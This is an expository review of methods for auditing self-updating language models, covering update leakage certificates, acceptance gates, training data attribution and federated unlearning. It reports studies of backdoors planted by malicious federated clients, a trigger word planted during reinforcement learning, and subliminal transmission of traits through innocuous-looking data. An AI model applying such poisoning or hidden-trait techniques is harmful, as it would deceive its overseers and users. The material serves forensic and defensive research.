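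$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{f_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{f_\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards learning the new task. The second is the average divergence from the old model, weighted by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, leakage from the policy update fell from 21.8% to 1.6% in Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.7% in Llama, and both models still learned the policy. The original letter bias exaggerates this benefit, but anchoring also cut leakage about fourfold compared with the shuffled version.

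Lower leakage made it possible to certify the anchored updates. A 5% certificate is a statistical guarantee that leakage is at most 5%. The procedure wrongly certifies an update with higher leakage no more than 5% of the time, even if the auditor watches the count and stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. None of the ordinary LoRA updates in the two main models qualified. The anchored medical, legal and policy updates all qualified after 200 to 1,750 questions, and qualified again on reserved questions after the researchers retrained them.

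Anchoring lost part of Qwen's small medical gain, and it did not get Mistral, a third model family, to 5% in most tests. Damage could also be severe in one area even when the average was low. One anchored version of the false-facts update leaked only 5.3% overall in Qwen, yet the anchored versions in the two main models changed about 90% of answers about entities related to the edited ones. The retailer should therefore test important subjects, such as product safety, separately.

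The guarantee also weakens with every update. If each update may change 5% of out-of-scope decisions, 20 updates could in principle change all of them. At 200 updates a day, that could happen in under two and a half hours. The test questions must not have influenced the update, so if a model learns from its own traffic, some of that traffic must be held back for testing.

### When an unchanged model gives different answers

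Usama and Qadir also compared each model with itself. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly affects how the processor rounds its calculations. In the two main models, changing the batch size altered 0.7% to 0.95% of multiple-choice decisions. No certificate can go below this rate, because the test can't distinguish these changes from the effects of an update.

In open-ended chat, the floor was much higher. The researchers gave the models 2,000 prompts, always took the most probable next token, and used another model to check whether the two responses to each prompt had substantially the same content. Re-batching the unchanged model altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

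Ordinary updates changed between 40% and 51% of responses, so they clearly had an effect beyond this variation. Anchored updates in Qwen changed between 23% and 25%, about the same as a tiny random change to the weights. None of the updates came close to a 5% certificate. The percentages also depend on the judging model, and the researchers did not measure its error rate against human judgments.

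For the retailer, this means the right checkpoint may not reproduce Saturday's answer. The log should include the answer, and investigators should run the question many times before concluding that a version can't produce the false promise. They should also compare repeated runs of the old version to see how much its answers vary without any update.

### Testing a self-edit before accepting it

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added an acceptance gate like SoftModel's to SEAL. The gate compares the model with and without a proposed adapter on questions about passages it learned earlier. The operator chooses one of three criteria:

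- **Accuracy:** how much the share of correct answers falls.
- **Confidence:** how much less probable the model considers its own answers, measured in bits per token.
- **Divergence:** how far the new model's token probabilities depart from the old one's, also in bits per token.

If the adapter exceeds the limit, the program scales down the adapter's weights, searching for the largest factor between 0.1 and 1 that stays within the limit. If it finds none, it rejects the update. For example, with a limit of 7 points, an adapter that lowers accuracy on earlier passages by 12 points might pass with its weights multiplied by 0.6.

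Hoy and Celik tested each setting in 12 runs of eight successive updates to Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the final model's accuracy with that of the original model and added up the differences over the eight steps:

| Criterion and limit | Sum over eight steps | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7 points | +0.397 | +5.0 points |
| Accuracy, 10 points | +0.330 | +4.1 points |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits | +0.216 | +2.7 points |
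| Confidence, 0.06 bits | +0.147 | +1.8 points |
| Divergence, 0.7 bits | +0.154 | +1.9 points |
| Divergence, 0.5 bits | −0.201 | −2.5 points |

The average gain was about 5 points. The paper describes the best result as a 40% improvement, but that figure is the sum in the first row. Individual steps had standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points, so the ranking of the criteria is uncertain. The published results include no run without a gate, so they don't show how much forgetting the gate prevented. The stricter divergence limit left the model less accurate than before any updates, which suggests that keeping a model statistically close to its predecessor is not enough to preserve its knowledge.

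Weakening an adapter may also be a poor way to contain its side effects. When Usama and Qadir reduced their policy adapters to a quarter of their strength, the intended change fell from about 83 points to between 36 and 45, and leakage was still too high to certify. STABLE would not detect such leakage directly, because its gate tests the model only on passages from earlier updates. The retailer could add questions about unrelated subjects to the gate. If the gate weakens an update, the log must also include the scaling factor, because an auditor who repeated the training at full strength would get different weights.

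## Experiments on tracing behavior to training examples

The retailer can trace the false promise to Wednesday's update by searching the saved versions, but that update may contain hundreds of notes, and perhaps only a few of them caused the model to make the promise. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, meaning how differently the model would behave if it had never trained on that example.

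The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The operator deletes one note, repeats the training from Tuesday's weights and measures the difference:

$$\text{effect of removing } z = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights after the actual training, $\theta_{-z}$ is the weights after training without note $z$, and $f$ is a measure of behavior. A common choice for $f$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text, such as the correct answer about refunds. To compute $\theta_{-z}$ for each of 300 notes, the operator would have to retrain the model 300 times. Most attribution methods use gradients to estimate the results of that retraining.

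### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss on $N$ examples. Deleting one example shifts this lowest point slightly, and the influence function estimates how much the shift changes the loss on a test question:

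$$f(\theta^*_{-z}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The last term, the example's gradient, measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight. The Hessian, $H$, is a matrix that measures how sharply the training loss curves around $\theta^*$. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and very small where it curves sharply. The gradient of the test loss, $\nabla f$, then converts this movement into a change in behavior.

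In a simple example, a model has one weight and ten training examples, each with a target number. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between the weight and the target, so the best weight is the average target, which is 5 here. One example has a target of 14. Its gradient is $5 - 14 = -9$ and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the example changes the weight by $-9/10 = -0.9$. The other nine targets average 4, so the actual change is −1.

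The formula assumes that there is a single best solution and that training reached it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that neural networks generally meet neither condition, so researchers insert the final weights instead. The formula is a particularly poor fit for a model that updates every day. Applied to a week's data, it assumes that Friday's weights are still the best possible for Monday's notes, although the model may have forgotten much of what it learned from them. Researchers have extended the formula to training in stages. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020), for instance, estimates how pretraining data affects a fine-tuned model.

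The Hessian is also impractically large, with $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a compact approximation called EK-FAC to compute influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a training text's influence fell to almost zero when the text contained the key phrases in reverse order.

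Later studies disagree about how far to trust influence scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small language models on controlled selections of data and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average, although some did not contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

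### TracIn

Instead of asking where training would have ended, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the test loss while training is under way. A training step on example $z$ moves the weights against the gradient of $z$. If the test question has a similar gradient, the step also lowers the test loss. Their method, TracIn, adds up these effects over saved checkpoints $c$:

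$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z, \theta_c) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_c)$$

The learning rate $\eta_c$ sets the size of the step. Suppose it is 0.1 and the two gradients at one checkpoint are $(2, -1)$ and $(3, 1)$. Their dot product is 5, so a step on the training example lowers the test loss by about 0.5. If the gradients at a later checkpoint are $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, their dot product is −4 and the step raises the test loss by about 0.4. The total score over the two checkpoints is 0.1.

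The theory behind the method requires plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. In practice, developers train models on groups of examples and usually use a more complicated optimizer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that computing gradients only at selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

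TracIn also measures an example's immediate effect, not how much of it lasted. If the model learned a wrong price from Monday's note and Thursday's training corrected it, the note could still score high for the wrong price. A retailer investigating an answer from Saturday needs to know how much of the note's effect remained by then.

### How later training changes an early example's effect

To find out what remained, an investigator has to follow the example's effect through every later training step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use this approximation for removing example $z$ from step $s$ of a training run that ends with weights $\theta_T$:

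$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

Without training example $z$, the weights right after step $s$ would have differed by $\eta_s \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$. Each later step multiplies this difference by $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ describes the curvature of the loss on that step's data. This factor is 0.5 in the earlier example of a single weight that moves halfway to its target at each update.

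Other values give very different results. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, the factor is 0.6, and only 0.6% of the difference remains after ten steps. A neural network's loss can also curve downward. With a curvature of −0.5 and the same learning rate, the factor is 1.05, and the difference grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. Later training can also spread an example's effect to weights that the example did not originally change. If all four entries of a two-weight model's Hessian are 1, a difference of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.9, -0.1)$ after one step.

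The same example can have a large influence at one point in training and very little at another. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, data from a very brief period at the start of training had a large influence on the final model. Influence was low for most of the run and rose again towards the end. They also show that an early example loses influence when similar examples follow it, because the model learns much the same thing from the later ones. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicts that influence can change sign when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and reports shifts in influence at known stages of language model training.

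### The records each method needs

Unrolling methods follow an effect through the training steps. Exact unrolling requires the weights from every step. Bae and colleagues' version, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in their tests). SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods in those tests, especially for models trained in several stages. For the retailer, each day's update would be a natural segment.

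*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It starts from the finished model and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the test loss. It then works backward through training one step at a time, calculating how much each example in that step contributed. Storing every intermediate model would take too much space, so the program rebuilds each one from the nearest checkpoint (*GUILD*, 2026). One backward pass scores every example for one test question. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, the operator adds up their scores.

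| Method | Weights needed | Other records needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | A checkpoint from before the example | Training text, order, seeds, settings | Everything else in the training stays the same |
| Influence function | The final weights | Training text | Training reached a single best solution |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Training text, learning rates | Steps are small, and the checkpoints represent the steps between them |
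| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | Training text, settings | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment |
| MAGIC | Every intermediate state, saved or rebuilt | Training text, exact order, seeds, settings | Small changes to the data have smoothly varying effects |

An operator that keeps enough data to replay an update exactly can therefore use any of these methods, but one that keeps only the current weights and the training text can use only influence functions, which do not account for when each example appeared in training.

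### Agreement with actual retraining

Researchers usually test attribution scores by retraining the model many times, each time without a different random set of examples, and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted changes. It is 1 if the method ranks all the changes correctly and about 0 if the method does no better than chance.

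Ilyas and Engstrom ran this test on Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, which they fine-tuned with LoRA adapters on instructions and answers. When they removed random 1% subsets, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while those of two established methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, were no better than guessing. MAGIC also correctly predicted how much a behavior would change, as well as which removal would change it most. Its accuracy declined as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, so it may be less accurate for the retailer if the faulty notes make up a large part of Wednesday's update.

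For each test question, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. That is far less than 300 retraining runs, but an operator investigating 100 answers would need 100 such calculations. The method also fixes the order of the data and all random choices, so its predictions are about one particular model, not the average result of similar training runs. This is an advantage in an investigation, because a complaint is also about one particular model.

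Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traced much of the error in unrolling methods to formulas that assume plain gradient descent, although developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate they tried, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with actual retraining from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the correlation was only 0.28 even with AdamW accounted for. Every step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate, so attribution becomes less accurate as training gets longer. An update log should therefore record the optimizer and its settings.

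In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (November 2026) showed that even an exact derivative can fail badly over a long training run. They trained small language models from scratch on half web text and half arithmetic, then used MAGIC to estimate which blocks of text had helped the models solve a type of problem missing from the training data. In the model with 86 million weights, the quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22.

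The same method worked very well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues applied it to four separate 100-step stretches in a model with 152 million weights and checked its predictions against 48 retraining runs for each stretch. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. A simpler score based on gradients at a single checkpoint had an LDS close to zero. A self-applied update on a few hundred notes is closer in length to these stretches than to a full training run, so it falls in the range where attribution has the best experimental support.

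Even accurate scores can be misread. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the optimizer or the number of examples per step, the rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A note that was harmful in Wednesday's run might therefore have been harmless in another run on the same notes. Patterns across whole types of text were more stable. Worked examples of arithmetic were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so an investigator who looked only at the harmful list might have deleted all of them. When the researchers deleted them and continued the training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks.

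### Finding the source of a fact

The retailer's false promise resembles a learned fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on learned facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. To be certain of each fact's source, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts that it couldn't have learned anywhere else. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the documents stating a fact above the other documents.

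Tracing facts to their source documents was much harder when the same fact appeared in many documents. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. A standard keyword search, which doesn't use the model, did well throughout.

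The researchers traced the failures to averaging. Only a few tokens in each document contained the fact, and the scores of all the other tokens drowned them out. The usual loss also plays down exactly the tokens that the model has learned best. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

so a token with a probability of 99% keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds version and used only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the success of the simplest gradient method from 1% to 100%.

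A document counts as correct in these percentages if it states the fact, even if the model would behave the same without it. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. The retailer should start with an ordinary text search for refund notes, then use attribution to look for causes that the search can't find.

### Training data that the model wrote itself

Like a replay of logged notes, all of these methods hold the rest of the training data fixed. But without one of Wednesday's notes, the model might have written different ones on Thursday. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that when an example can influence later data this way, replaying the recorded data can't in general reveal the example's full effect. An operator who knew how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data would still need to know how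 removing the example changes the probability of each sequence.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose Wednesday's notes lead the model to make false promises, customers complain on Thursday, and the model then writes itself strict notes about refunds. A replay that removes only Wednesday's notes keeps the strict ones, so Wednesday's notes appear purely harmful. But without the false promises, customers would not have complained, the model would not have written the strict notes, and it might have been more likely to make false promises by Saturday.

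Rege shows that recorded data can be enough in a simpler setting, where the model affects its later data only through choices whose probabilities are known. A language model's operator has access to its token probabilities, so in principle the operator could reweight each logged note by how much more or less likely the changed model would be to write it. But these ratios quickly become extreme. If every token in a 500-token note becomes 1% less likely, the whole note becomes about 150 times less likely. The operator also doesn't know how customers would have reacted to different answers.

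Reinforcement learning is a common form of training on self-generated data, because the model learns from its own scored responses. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B during reinforcement learning by giving extra reward to some early responses that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". A short round of fine-tuning had already taught the model to associate this word with another invented one. In a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses made the behavior 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference, which showed that the rewarded responses had helped cause the behavior.

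The attribution methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything at all. They picked out the responsible steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the planted word, did about as well. Distinguishing individual responses was harder. In three training runs with the same settings, a method based on gradient direction ranked a response with the planted word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second run's model, that run's figure fell from 62% to 53%.

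Nautiyal had to generate new responses because the training logs contained only fingerprints of the originals. An investigator can't compute a gradient from a fingerprint, so the operator of a self-updating model also needs to keep the text.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

So far, an investigator could at least hope to recognize a harmful note by reading it. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

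1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats."
2. It continues sequences of numbers, for example "845, 778, 982".
3. A "student" model trains on these numbers, which never mention cats.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student model sometimes named the teacher's favorite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it when the teacher and student shared a base model. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that researchers have also shown similar transmission through code, mathematical reasoning and paraphrased text.

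A model that writes its own training data automatically meets the shared-base condition. Suppose the retailer restores Tuesday's version and replays Thursday's notes on delivery times, after staff have checked that none of them mentions refunds. The model that wrote those notes still had Wednesday's faulty update, so replaying them might pass some of that model's tendencies to the restored one. The animal experiments don't show whether a false refund policy would spread this way, but reviewers can't rule it out by reading the notes, because the notes may teach more than their visible content.

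Tests of the updated model may also miss the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that the trait can disappear when the model's general instructions in testing differ from those in training. A trait that doesn't appear in the retailer's tests could therefore still appear under the instructions the model receives in use.

Attribution works from gradients, so it might identify text that caused a behavior even when that text looks harmless to a human reader. Weckbecker and colleagues tested this on three models of 1 to 7 billion weights, using three animals for each model. They used attribution to rank the teacher's number sequences, trained new students on parts of the ranking, and asked each student 200 times for its favorite animal. For one model and the animal "dog", training on the top-ranked 30% of sequences had as much effect as training on the full dataset,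 and so did training on the top-ranked 10% of tokens. For "elephant" in the same model, the ranking worked much less well.

EK-FAC was the most consistent of the attribution methods. It separated influential from uninfluential data to some degree in every case at the level of single tokens, but had no statistically detectable effect in three of the nine cases at the level of whole sequences. Simpler gradient comparisons had no significant effect in more than a third of settings. The researchers could not explain why a method worked for some combinations of model and animal but not others.

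The strongest signal usually came from "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different favorite animals would have continued the sequence differently. Finding them requires access to such teachers, which an outside investigator is unlikely to have. An operator with saved versions could instead give Thursday's notes to Tuesday's version and mark each token that Tuesday's version would not have chosen, but none of these experiments tried this with successive versions of a self-updating model.

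Weckbecker and colleagues also had to specify which animal the attribution methods should search for. Attribution could help the retailer find the source of a behavior someone has already noticed, but it is much less suited to checking a new update for traits nobody suspects.

### Attribution as evidence

The case for using attribution as forensic evidence is strongest when MAGIC is applied to a short update. The calculation is about the actual model, its predictions closely match the results of retraining, and an outside expert with the same records can repeat it. It can also identify text that no human reader would suspect, and it takes far less computing than retraining without each of hundreds of notes in turn.

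However, these successes mostly involve removing small random sets of examples, while an investigator usually wants to remove the specific notes that seem responsible, which may all contain the same information. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions may miss redundant examples whose effect appears only when all of them are removed, and it checks its method using 270 small models trained with different groups removed. Results can also change with the method, the test question and the random seed, so a company could try several combinations and report only the ranking that suits it best.

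Attribution scores are therefore better used to choose which training examples to test by retraining. These tests add little work for a self-applied update, because attribution works best on short training runs, which are also the quickest to repeat. The thousand-step adapter run in the AuditableLLM experiment took about a minute.

Suppose attribution identifies two groups in Wednesday's update: 20 notes that misstate the refund policy and 40 that show the model giving customers whatever they ask for. Starting from Tuesday's weights, the retailer can train one version on all the notes, one without the first group, one without the second and one without either. If false promises disappear only in the last version, each group was enough to cause them, and removing just one would have wrongly suggested that it had no effect. For comparison, the retailer should also train three versions with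 20, 40 and 60 random notes removed, and it should repeat every run with several seeds. If each run takes a minute, training all seven versions with five seeds each would take 35 minutes.

No comparable test is practical for a behavior that a large model learned in its original training. Investigators would have to rely on attribution alone, over the kind of long training run in which Lee and colleagues' scores failed.

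## What federated learning shows about recording and removing updates

The retailer can retrain its model without a suspicious group of notes because it has every note in its log. Operators of federated learning usually can't do this. In federated learning, many devices or organizations train one model together while keeping their data to themselves, so the operator receives small weight updates and may never see the examples behind them. Some contributors later turn out to be faulty or malicious, and others ask the operator to remove what they contributed. Researchers have studied such removals since 2020, and their results give some idea of how a history of updates can be used.

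### One round, and why removal is difficult

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the approach at Google for data on phones, which can be too private or too large to collect in a data center. One round works like this:

1. A server sends the current weights to the participating devices, or clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
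3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between its new weights and the old ones.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the weights.

In the usual rule, federated averaging, clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the update from client $i$, $n_i$ is that client's number of examples, and $n$ is the total. Averaging models this way took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than combining the clients' gradients after every training step.

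Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data train a single weight that starts at 0. Their targets are 2 for client A, 4 for client B and 12 for client C, whose data are wrong. As in the earlier one-weight example, each client moves its copy halfway to its target in each round. The first updates are +1, +2 and +6, which average +3, so the weight becomes 3. The next updates are −0.5, +0.5 and +4.5, which average +1.5, so the weight becomes 4.5.

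The operator then discovers C's error. Averaging only the stored updates from A and B gives a weight of 1.5 after both rounds, but the weight would be 2.25 if C had never taken part. The stored second-round updates are wrong because A and B computed them from a weight that C had already raised to 3. A's update in that round lowers the weight, but A would have raised it if C had been absent.

### FedEraser: old sizes, new directions

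Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, built FedEraser to correct the stored updates without repeating all the training. During normal training, the server keeps every client's update from every second round. To remove a client, it goes back to the initial model and repeats four steps for each stored round:

1. The remaining clients train the partly rebuilt model on their own data, but for only half as long as in the original training.
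2. The server rescales each new update $\hat{u}$ to the size of the same client's stored update $u$.
3. The server averages the rescaled updates.
4. It adds the average to the rebuilt model.

The formula for the rescaling is

$$\tilde{u} = \lVert u \rVert\, \frac{\hat{u}}{\lVert \hat{u} \rVert}$$

The first stored round needs no correction, because the initial model contains nothing from the removed client. In the one-weight example, with both rounds stored, the first round gives 1.5. From 1.5, A and B would both raise the weight, and their stored updates each have a size of 0.5, so the rebuilt weight is 2. This is closer to the correct 2.25 than the 1.5 from the uncorrected updates.

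Using half the rounds and half the local training should make removal about four times as fast as retraining. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 3.4 to 4.8 times in simulations with 20 clients, using four datasets of census records, shopping histories, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). FedEraser's accuracy differed from that of retrained models by 0.61% on average. Adding up the old updates without correcting them took less than a second but reached only 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.2% for FedEraser.

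The researchers also ran an attack designed to detect whether a given example was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's F1 score, which combines its precision and the share of training examples it finds, fell from 0.951 before the removal to 0.629 afterward, slightly below its score on a retrained model. This is reasonable evidence that little of the client's data remained detectable, at least to that attack.

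Some methods store no history. In a later paper, also titled *Federated Unlearning* (2022), the departing client reverses its own training, and the remaining clients then repair the model in a few rounds. This used 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining. The method suits people who withdraw for privacy reasons, but it needs the departing client's cooperation, which an attacker is unlikely to give.

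### FedRecover: estimating the updates

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that when malicious clients attack a model, it may be unclear in which round the attack began, and so which earlier version is clean. Retraining from the start would be safe, but every client would have to take part again. FedRecover moves most of that work to the server, which stores every version of the model and every client's update.

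Here, clients report gradients, and the server moves the weights against them. To rebuild the model, the server estimates the gradient that an honest client would have reported if the malicious clients had been absent:

$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + \tilde{H}(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

The client computed its stored gradient $\bar{g}$ at the old weights $\bar{w}$. The rebuilt model has weights $\hat{w}$, and $\tilde{H}$ approximates the curvature of the client's loss, which determines how fast the gradient changes between $\bar{w}$ and $\hat{w}$.

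In the one-weight example, if the loss is half the squared distance to the target, A's gradient in the second round was $3 - 2 = 1$ and the curvature is 1. The rebuilt weight is 1.5 instead of 3, so the estimated gradient is $1 + 1 \times (1.5 - 3) = -0.5$. With a learning rate of 0.5, this moves the weight up by 0.25, exactly as A would have done. The same calculation for B gives +1.25, and averaging the two changes brings the rebuilt weight to the correct 2.25.

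The estimate is exact here because the curvature never changes. In a neural network the curvature changes and errors build up, so the server requests real updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five, as well as whenever an estimate looks suspiciously large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed part of this schedule requires about 222 rounds of real training, a reduction of 89%.

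The measured savings were close to that. In one simulation with MNIST, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger worked every time before the recovery and 1% of the time afterward, and the recovered model had a test error of 7%. Retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. The method also did well on clothing images, shopping records and movement data from 30 people's smartphones. Reusing the stored updates without correction gave models that were hardly better than random guessing.

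FedRecover generally did as well as retraining even when some malicious clients went undetected, but with federated averaging it fell behind once 40% or more of them were missed.

The experiments needed up to 200 gigabytes of storage, and Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients each taking part in 100 rounds would need about 100 terabytes, even with a small image model. They also prove that the recovered model stays close to a retrained one, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, an assumption they acknowledge may not hold for neural networks.

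### Certified recovery and keeping less history

Later methods try to store less. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Crab, which stores updates only from the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most. Within those rounds, it keeps the 70% of client updates that agreed best with the average, or about 42% of all updates. After an attack, the server returns to the latest stored version of the model that the malicious clients had not affected too much, and corrects the later updates much as FedEraser does.

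In a simulation with 20 clients, half of them malicious, accuracy on MNIST had dropped to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The rollback itself saved little here because the latest acceptable version came from the second or third of 40 rounds.

"Certified" suggests more than the proof delivers. It limits the distance between the recovered model $\tilde{M}$ and a retrained model $M$ by measuring both from a common starting point $M_0$:

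$$\lVert \tilde{M} - M \rVert \le \lVert \tilde{M} - M_0 \rVert + \lVert M - M_0 \rVert$$

Under the proof's assumptions, both models stay within a certain distance of $M_0$, which limits how far apart they can be. However, $M_0$ is the version the server rolled back to, and the "retrained" model in the proof also starts there. Any harm already in that version is in both models, so the certificate doesn't rule it out. The limit also loosens with every round of training.

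Crab's selective storage is worse for accountability than for recovery. It may discard a malicious client's updates before anyone suspects the client. Jiang and colleagues treat such a client's effect as negligible, but an investigator would have no record of what the client sent.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that requires even less stored data, only the malicious clients' updates from the last ten rounds. FAUN averages these updates, uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby change that would do the most damage, and subtracts the result from the current model. After up to ten rounds of this, the honest clients resume normal training.

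The researchers compared the methods on MNIST after six of 20 simulated clients had reduced accuracy to 70.4%:

| Method | Accuracy after recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 seconds |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 seconds |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 seconds |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 seconds |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 seconds |

FedRecover and FedEraser, two methods designed to avoid retraining, both took longer than retraining. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both. FedRecover is meant to reduce the work done by phones, not total computing time, and Zhao and colleagues ran FedEraser for all 200 rounds, which removes the advantage of skipping every second one. Still, whether a method takes less work than retraining depends on whose work is counted.

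FAUN also raised a news classifier's accuracy from 56.8% to 89.4%, close to the 90.3% achieved by retraining. But it depends on clean data that the server may not have. It also produces a new version instead of restoring an old one, so that version needs its own log entry and tests.

All these methods rely on a central server to keep the history. *PDLRecover* (2025) is designed for recovery in fully decentralized learning, where no single operator has the complete record.

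### Secure aggregation hides what the log needs

An update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so many federated systems hide individual updates from the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) is an early proposal for doing this. In the widely used version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

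Suppose A and B agree on 10, A and C on 3, and B and C on 7. In the second round of the example, their messages would be:

- A: $-0.5 + 10 + 3 = 12.5$
- B: $0.5 - 10 + 7 = -2.5$
- C: $4.5 - 3 - 7 = -5.5$

The messages add up to 4.5, the true total, because every random number is added once and subtracted once. The server gets the correct average, +1.5, but can't attribute it to C. Real systems use much larger random numbers for every weight. They also need to handle phones that disconnect, because a missing message leaves its partners' random numbers in the total. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) describes the standard remedy, which splits each secret into shares and requires at least a set number of them to rebuild it.

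This protection conflicts with logging each person's updates, which FedEraser, FedRecover, Crab and FAUN all need. With secure aggregation, the server can still log who took part in a round, which version they started from and the sum of their updates. If the round damaged the model, the operator can roll back the whole round, but it can't calculate C's contribution or remove it alone.

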